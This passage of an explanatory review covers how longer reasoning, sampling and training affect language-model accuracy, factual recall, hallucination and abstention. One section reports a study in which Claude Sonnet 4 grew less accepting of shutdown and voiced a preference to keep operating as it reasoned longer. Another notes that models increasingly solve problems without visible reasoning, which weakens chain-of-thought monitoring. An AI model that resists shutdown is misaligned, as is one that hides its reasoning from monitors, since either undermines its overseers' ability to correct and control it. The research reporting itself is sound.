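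A little reasoning sometimes helped even when further reasoning didn't. On counting tasks with mathematical distractions, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did better with short reasoning than with none, then levelled off as reasoning grew longer. Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning and became less accurate the longer it reasoned.

In the logic puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on how length was varied. All nine models were less accurate in their longer attempts, yet several improved when told to reason for longer. Gema and colleagues suggest that explicit budgets may limit undirected exploration, since in the longest natural attempts the models tested many hypotheses and repeatedly questioned earlier deductions. Another explanation is that an attempt often runs long because it has already gone wrong. In that case, the error is partly what causes the length, and cutting the attempt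 short wouldn't fix it. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that errors were more scattered in naturally longer attempts, but usually not when models were given larger budgets.

These results don't show that long reasoning is generally harmful. The same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. The instruction to use every token is artificial, although the Claude models still lost accuracy on the tasks with mathematical distractions when the prompt said they needn't use the whole budget. Newer models may not have the same faults as these nine.

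### Longer reasoning and self-preservation

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes. One set, Survival Instinct, includes a question about how a model feels about its developers unplugging it in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent, and for R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72 percent.

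Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate but mostly discussed the question in practical terms. With 16,384 tokens, its language became more emotional and introspective, though it often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated. The test measured answers to multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that the model would act to prevent a shutdown.

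Sonnet 4 was the only model that declined consistently on this set, and most results on the other sets were flat or noisy. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models gave fewer of the desired answers when reasoning was turned on, but longer reasoning made little difference beyond that. A safety test at one reasoning length may therefore miss behaviour that appears at another, even with the same weights.

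### Correcting mistakes without outside feedback

Longer reasoning gives a model a chance to find its own mistakes, but also a chance to abandon a correct answer. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$. When it reconsiders, it corrects a wrong answer with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. Its new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1 - h) + (1 - a)g$$

Suppose that reconsidering corrects a wrong answer with probability $g = 0.2$ and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability $h = 0.1$. A model whose first answers are right 50 percent of the time then improves to 55 percent, while one that starts at 80 percent falls to 76 percent. If these rates stay the same, repeated reconsideration brings both models toward $g/(g + h)$, or about 67 percent. Reconsidering is therefore most useful when the first answer is often wrong, or when the model can reliably tell a wrong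 answer from a right one.

In the revision experiments by Snell and colleagues, $h$ was about 0.38. If that rate had held for every revision, accuracy would have settled at no more than 72 percent, even if the model had corrected every wrong answer. *Thinking Long, but Short* cites studies in which some reasoning models also found the correct answer, then dropped it and followed a longer, incorrect line of reasoning. Models lengthened their reasoning mainly by revising it, and the number of times they wrote "Wait" grew in proportion to the length, but the extra revisions didn't reliably improve accuracy.

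Self-correction can still work. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIME 2025 problem with two overlapping families of solutions. A base model missed the overlap, while a version trained with RLVR checked for it and got the right answer without being told that anything was wrong. The check worked because the problem contained the information needed to find the overlap.

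### Reasoning as a trained skill

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems, allowing both up to 8,192 tokens per answer. The base model solved 10.0 percent of the problems on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3 percent. Although the token limit was the same, training doubled the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens and raised the use of "Wait" from 0.3 to about 5.7 times per answer.

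The researchers then tested whether they could get the same gain from the base model without training it. Forcing it to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. Next they used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected only about 4 percent of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4 percent and made the answers almost as long as the trained model's.

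Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of these later choices. The trained model had learned which choices to make at particular points in a solution, and a rule that only prolongs the reasoning doesn't supply that skill. The token-swapping method also requires training, because it uses the trained model at every step.

Measuring how much of a gain credited to "test-time compute" comes from training requires testing both the older and the newer model with short and long token budgets. For example, an older model might score 20 percent with the short budget and 25 percent with the long one, while a newer, trained model scores 40 and 70 percent. Of the total gain of 50 percentage points, 5 come from giving the older model more tokens, 20 come from training at the short budget, and the remaining 25 require both training and the longer budget. Hariri and colleagues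 warn that published comparisons often change several things at once, including the training data, the reasoning style and the budget.

Training can also reduce the benefit of a larger budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that RLVR with a fixed token budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the gains from longer reasoning. Appending "Wait" didn't restore those gains. At a limit of about 64,000 tokens, it added around 2,600 tokens to the average answer on AIME and 2,700 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on both had already levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

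### Solving problems without written reasoning

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity, and to some changes in model architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the ability improves as base models get better at predicting text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports more problem-solving without visible reasoning.

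This makes it harder to separate the effects of training and search. Better pretraining can turn a problem that once took a thousand tokens of reasoning into one that the model answers immediately, and a larger reasoning budget will then add little on that problem. Turning off written reasoning also no longer shows what a model can do without reasoning, because the network may carry out intermediate steps internally before it produces a token, and token counts don't include those steps.

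## Factual errors: missing facts and facts the model cannot recall

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never learned the fact, which probably explains DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday. It may instead have learned the fact but fail to recall it when asked. Or it may produce the right answer in some samples while the system returns a wrong one.

Better selection can pick out a right answer that is already among the samples, and longer reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact. A fact the model never learned has to come from an outside source or further training.

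Checking whether the right answer appears among many samples isn't enough to tell whether a model lacks a fact or can't recall it. The answer may appear by luck, and a model can also hold information about it without producing it in 1,000 samples.

### Right answers that never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in the open models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, chosen because their answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times without reasoning first, and another language model graded the answers.

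To measure knowledge of a fact, they tested how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to question $q$, including different wordings, $W$ the set of plausible wrong answers, and $S(q, a)$ the score of answer $a$. Then

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, w)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so $K$ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the score ranks correctly. It equals 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

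Some of the scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another score came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token it processes. After the model has processed a question and a proposed answer, the probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones that the model answered correctly.

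The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any output-based score for every model and type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. When asked to judge proposed answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

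The researchers also used the scores to choose among the samples. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.3% |

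Selecting answers with the probe gave a relative gain of 12 percent over greedy decoding, but all 1,000 samples were wrong on 56 percent of the questions. The researchers added the true answer to the candidates for these questions, and the probe ranked it first on 9 percent of all questions. If the models had produced those answers, the gain over greedy decoding would have been about 40 percentage points larger.

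Out of every 100 questions, the probe selected a right answer on about 24. On about 21 others, the samples included a right answer but the probe selected a wrong one. On about 9, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it. On the remaining 47 or so, the model produced no right answer and the probe didn't rank the true one first. The probe therefore failed to select a right answer from the samples more often than it identified one the model hadn't produced, although Gekhman and colleagues point out that some of the right answers among the samples may have been guesses.

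### What the probe can show

The probe's training data excluded the test facts, so the probe couldn't have learned the answers during training. When it ranks an answer correctly, the information must come from the model's internal state. But this information may be much less than what people usually mean by knowing a fact.

$K$ depends only on the order of the scores. In the Volvo example, the ranking was perfect even though the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8.0 percent chance of being right, compared with 6.5 percent for "BMW Group".

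The true answer can also come first by luck or elimination. With five wrong candidates, a random ranking puts it first one time in six. A probe that detects problems with the wrong candidates can do better than chance without any direct evidence for the right one. Recognition without production occurred on 9 percent of questions, or 7.2 percent under a stricter count that also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1 percent.

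The researchers could add the true answer because they already had it. The experiment shows that the models' internal states often favour an answer once someone supplies it, but it doesn't provide a way to find that answer. The models received each question in only one wording and answered without reasoning, so a different prompt might have produced some of the missing answers.

The way models learn may explain why they can recognise facts they cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. A model may therefore recognise a fact that it has only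 partly learned or partly forgotten.

The same paper found a similar pattern in tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the most obscure data, the models could neither produce nor confirm the right value. For somewhat better-covered data, they could confirm it but not produce it, and for the best-covered data they could do both.

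### Encoding and recall in larger models

Probes need access to a model's internal state, which most commercial developers don't provide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only models' answers to distinguish missing facts ("empty shelves") from facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve ("lost keys"). Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Thirteen models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered every question eight times.

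One fact concerns Bobby Paterson, the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The tests work as follows:

- **Encoding.** The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and has to complete the sentence. In a second version, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the graded answers are right in at least one version. The model isn't allowed to reason first.
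- **Knowledge.** The model answers four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask in reverse which band Paterson formed with the others. The model has to get more than half of the answers right on all four. The researchers ran this test both with and without reasoning, which they call thinking.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts according to the paper's introduction, or 26 to 34 percent according to its results section. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent.

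The encoding test is easier to pass than the knowledge test, and this difference exaggerates the gap. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each task or question, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99 percent of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66 percent. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the exaggeration is smaller than in this example. The gap doesn't come entirely from the reverse questions, because GPT-5 passed both forward questions for only 83 percent of the facts it had encoded.

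Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least popular fifth. But without thinking, it recalled 85 percent of the encoded facts from the popular pages and only 63 percent from the obscure ones. Most models also did worse on the reverse questions than on the forward ones. With multiple-choice answers, the reverse questions were about as easy as the forward ones, or easier, so the models could often recognise the right answer even when they couldn't produce it.

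In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and fewer than 20 percent of the facts that had failed the encoding test. This is consistent with thinking mainly helping a model reach stored information. The models may instead have inferred some of the recovered facts from other facts, but the questions didn't require several steps of deduction.

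Thinking also made these models' answers more consistent. More varied guesses alone would have made the right answer more likely to appear at least once in eight attempts, but not in nearly all eight. When Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, they found roughly that pattern. The models became more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less likely to do so consistently. Training a model to reason may therefore help recall more than asking it to write more.

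These results look very different from those of *Inside-Out*, which found no sign that the model had the answer to nearly half the questions. The facts and tests were different, but model size also matters. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Recall failures didn't fall in the same way, and became a larger share of the errors. Missing facts are therefore a bigger part of the problem for small models, while most of the 2025 frontier models' errors on WikiProfile were failures of recall.

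This finding applies to facts that the models had a good chance of learning. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, and the researchers picked facts that models were likely to have encoded. High encoding rates for these facts are weak evidence of whether models encode private birthdays, unpublished company records or events after training.

### How reasoning helps recall

It is less clear why reasoning should help with a factual question, such as who wrote a particular book, than with a calculation. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, models whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the source of the questions in *Inside-Out*.

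Turning reasoning on raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The advantage often grew as the number of samples rose towards 100, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. With reasoning, the models therefore reached answers that they rarely found through repeated direct attempts. Breaking questions into steps was probably not the main reason for the gain, because about 90 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact and the more complex ones didn't benefit more.

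Part of the gain came from extra computation. The network runs a new round of calculations for every token it processes, and the calculations for later tokens can use the results. Extra tokens may therefore help even if the text is meaningless. The paper calls this the computational buffer effect.

The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model then answered 26.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning. On EntityQuestions, it got 55.4 percent right instead of 45.7 percent. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

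When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct year, 2018, both with the repeated sentence and with its own reasoning, which contained little more than the question restated and a plan to search for the answer.

On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with more dummy text up to about 2,048 tokens, apart from small fluctuations, then declined at 4,096 tokens and beyond. Even at its best, dummy text didn't fully match real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

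The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list without the tenth king, and it again answered correctly. Given dummy text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

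They repeated this test on both question sets. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. Even with reasoning turned off, these facts helped much more than dummy text of similar length. The encoding test in WikiProfile may work partly the same way, since it gives the model about 100 words of related text before the model has to produce the fact.

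Priming can also mislead a model, because the intermediate facts come from the same model and may be wrong. A version of Gemini with web search checked these facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4 percent of attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct, and in 26.4 percent of attempts with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

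Hard questions probably explain part of this difference, since they lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller but consistent effect in the same direction. Its size is uncertain because some of the success rates come from as few as ten attempts.

Keeping only attempts whose stated facts were all correct would have raised average accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. But this method needs a reliable way to check the facts, and a system that can check them on the web could also look up the answer directly.

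### Which failures each kind of search can recover

If the right answer is the model's most likely answer but can be written in several ways, a majority vote that counts those versions together could recover it. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. About half of the probability for the first token went to tokens that could begin an accepted name, such as "Saint", "St" and "C", but none of them had more than 24 percent. Greedy decoding therefore chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which had 31 percent.

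Across nine Qwen and Llama models, tokens that could begin the right answer had at least 20 percent of the first-token probability in 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers. The share was highest in the largest models. But this measure overstates how often the right answer was available, because a wrong answer can begin with the same token. In about 80 percent of these cases, the model produced a suitable first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

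Voting will often fail on the remaining cases in large models. When the first token was wrong, large models tended to give it a higher probability than small models did. The average was 57 percent in the largest Qwen model and 31 percent in the smallest. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) took a majority vote over 32 direct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found only marginal gains, because the right answer was seldom the most common one.

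A judge can select a less common answer if it has the right information. The same model can work as the judge when it recognises a fact that it rarely produces, but it can't be relied on to reject outdated answers when facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace one invented fact with another. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the old and new answers.

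If none of the samples contains the right answer, a search can force the model to try different openings. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how much this might achieve by giving 16 open models the first token of the true answer. This corrected a fifth to a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens, depending on the model. The method is only a diagnostic test, because it requires the true answer. The first token is also a hint, just as someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris.

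The researchers controlled for this by comparing right and wrong openings of the same type and similar initial probability. Four models continued the right opening more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, where chance would give 50 percent. They then tried a search that didn't use the true answer, starting Llama-3.1 8B's response with each of 36 possible characters. At least one response was right for two-thirds of the questions, but selecting the most confident answer helped little because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong opening.

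Longer reasoning is better suited to recall failures, because it can change which answer the model favours. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 45.2 to 60.1 percent on trivia questions. Asking a model that already reasons to "think step-by-step" helped much less, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same questions from 90.8 to 91.5 percent.

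Sampling several chains of reasoning can recover still more facts. Sok and colleagues found that at least one of 16 sampled chains gave the right answer for 77 percent of the errors that the first-token cue had corrected in Llama-3.1 8B, and for 62 percent of those in the 70B model.

Training can also bring out facts that direct sampling almost never reaches. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct direct answers, after removing test questions that covered the same facts as the training questions. On questions from Google users that the original models had never answered correctly, even in 128 samples, the trained models were right at the first attempt 6 to 13 percent of the time. Some of these correct answers may be better guesses, but others are probably facts that the original models had stored and almost never produced. Across all the questions, the original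 models answered nearly as many correctly within 256 samples as the trained models did, so training had mainly made rare right answers more likely.

When a model never learned a fact, recalling related facts helps only if the missing fact follows from them. A model might recall Kalai's co-authors, employers and research topics, but it could not work out his date of birth from these.

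## Factual errors: guessing instead of declining to answer

If a model never learned a fact and can't look it up, the best response is to say "I don't know". The model can always produce this response, so search can help, but only if it detects that the model is guessing and the system then declines to answer.

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention the same, so it doesn't measure whether a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Researchers therefore also report the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. If it starts guessing on those 40 and gets 4 of them right, its accuracy rises from 40 to 44 percent, but its hallucination rate rises from 20 to 56 percent.

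### Longer reasoning and the decision to answer

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, without access to outside sources, on three question sets. SimpleQA asks for single facts, FACTS Parametric covers things people commonly want to know, and many FRAMES questions require combining several facts. The researchers told most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80 percent of questions when given it.

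Most models did not become consistently more accurate when they reasoned for longer. For example, o4-mini's accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets, even though its reasoning grew more than eightfold. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budgets often cut their reasoning short. They didn't improve further at 2,048 tokens.

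Hallucination rates often rose with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions at two levels of reasoning. On SimpleQA, 95 percent of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini's hallucination rate fell by 4.4 points, but 93 percent of the errors it avoided became abstentions, not correct answers. Longer reasoning mainly made gpt-oss-20b answer more often and Grok-3 mini less often. On FRAMES, by contrast, about 72 percent of the errors Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided with a larger reasoning budget became correct answers. FRAMES questions take several steps, which the model often didn't finish with the smaller budget.

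In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it kept returning to 2005, citing a list of fellows it could not consult, and gave that year as its answer.

Zhao and colleagues describe this pattern as confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that wrong final answers on SimpleQA first appeared 46 percent of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort, but only 17 percent at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer may still have appeared after more tokens than at low effort.

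### Voting for an abstention

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also tested majority voting over up to 15 samples on five of the models. Accuracy barely changed for most of them, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 4 points on SimpleQA. But the hallucination rate fell for every model, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided errors on SimpleQA became abstentions, from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97 percent for Qwen3-8B.

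Voting across several samples can replace a wrong guess with an abstention, because abstentions all count as the same answer while guesses are often scattered. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of 365 birthdays at random. A single sample is wrong about 70 percent of the time. In a vote of 15 samples, "I don't know" gets 4.5 votes on average and few guesses match, so the vote returns an abstention about 96 percent of the time. Voting can't produce an abstention if the model never abstains.

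### What a fixed model can't supply

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the flat accuracy. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model writes during a search, and $\hat{R}$ the answer that the search returns. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if they are independent. For any search that consults only the model,

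$$I(A; \hat{R}) \le I(A; T) \le I(A; \hat{p})$$

The search can get information about $A$ only from the model's output, which can reflect only what the model learned in training. More samples or longer reasoning may extract more of this information but can't add to it.

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If $m$ answers are equally likely, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{I(A; \hat{p}) + \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

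For a birthday that the model has no information about, $I$ is 0 and $m$ is 365, so the limit is 12 percent. The true limit is much lower, since a guess independent of the date is right only once in 365 times. A model that answers 60 percent of such questions will therefore get almost 60 percent of them wrong, however long it reasons.

The bound applies to information in the weights, not to what the model expresses in one direct answer, so it allows large gains when a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it. Zhao and colleagues found such gains when they turned reasoning on rather than lengthening it. The table gives percentages of SimpleQA questions.

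| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Wrong without reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled without any change to its weights, so its direct answers had left out much of what it had stored. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that reasoning reaches facts that repeated direct answers rarely produce. Qwen3-8B gained no accuracy but declined to answer far more often, as one would expect from a small model that had never learned most of the answers.

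Zhao and colleagues use arbitrary facts to represent obscure knowledge in general, but an obscure fact isn't necessarily missing from a model's weights. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

Flat accuracy also doesn't prove that a model has used everything it stored, because its reasoning may be poor at recall. In Ma and Hewitt's tests of reasoning models, a "think step-by-step" cue slightly improved recall but didn't help with mathematics, where the models already reasoned well. The bound is correct, but nobody can measure $I(A; \hat{p})$ directly in a model, so the bound can't show whether a particular error comes from missing information or poor recall.

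Extra reasoning helps more when the model can look up outside information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires finding obscure documents. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

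The bound also doesn't prevent a system from detecting ignorance, since conflicting answers can show that a model is guessing.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both pretraining and grading. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about a fifth of new statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A base model learns to imitate the text it was trained on, so it gives plausible dates for these people too. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the model will hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays, even if the training data contains no errors.

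This result applies only to base models whose probabilities match the data well. Further training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

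They propose stating a confidence target, $t$, in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should decline. A random birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

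In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of two models with similar accuracy but very different error rates. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

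This kind of grading may help explain why longer reasoning led several models to answer more questions, since a model rewarded only for correct answers gets no reward for declining. But it doesn't explain why Grok-3 mini declined more often. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause of these changes to future work.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed an influential way to detect guesses from repeated samples. The system draws several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

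$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which have a semantic entropy of 1.58 bits. Three matching dates would have an entropy of 0. A system can decline to answer whenever the entropy exceeds a chosen cut-off.

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Llama 2 and other models of the time, on trivia, biology and other subjects. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treats different wordings as different answers. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong, for instance by separating "1998" from "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

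Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 further samples were all wrong in the same way. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A score near or below chance follows largely from the definition, because when all the samples agree, their entropy is about as low as it can be.

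Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. The exact counts depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5; answers agree less at 1. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeated across all samples were wrong.

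Common misconceptions are especially hard to catch this way, because models learn them from many sources and repeat them confidently. On TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy scored only 0.58.

Reasoning may make disagreement between a model's sampled answers a less useful warning of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the chance rose from 38 to 51 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear how much this matters for recalling facts.

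A second model can catch some repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's internal state as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the probes were trained on a different set of questions.

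### Answering only when two samples agree

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way of using sampling to decide when newer models should abstain. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it declines. The table gives the percentages of 4,326 SimpleQA questions that each system answered correctly and wrongly. The percentages of wrong answers are differences between rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

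| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy. But GPT-5's share of correct answers fell by only 7 points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 30. For all four models, the check is worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a correct one.

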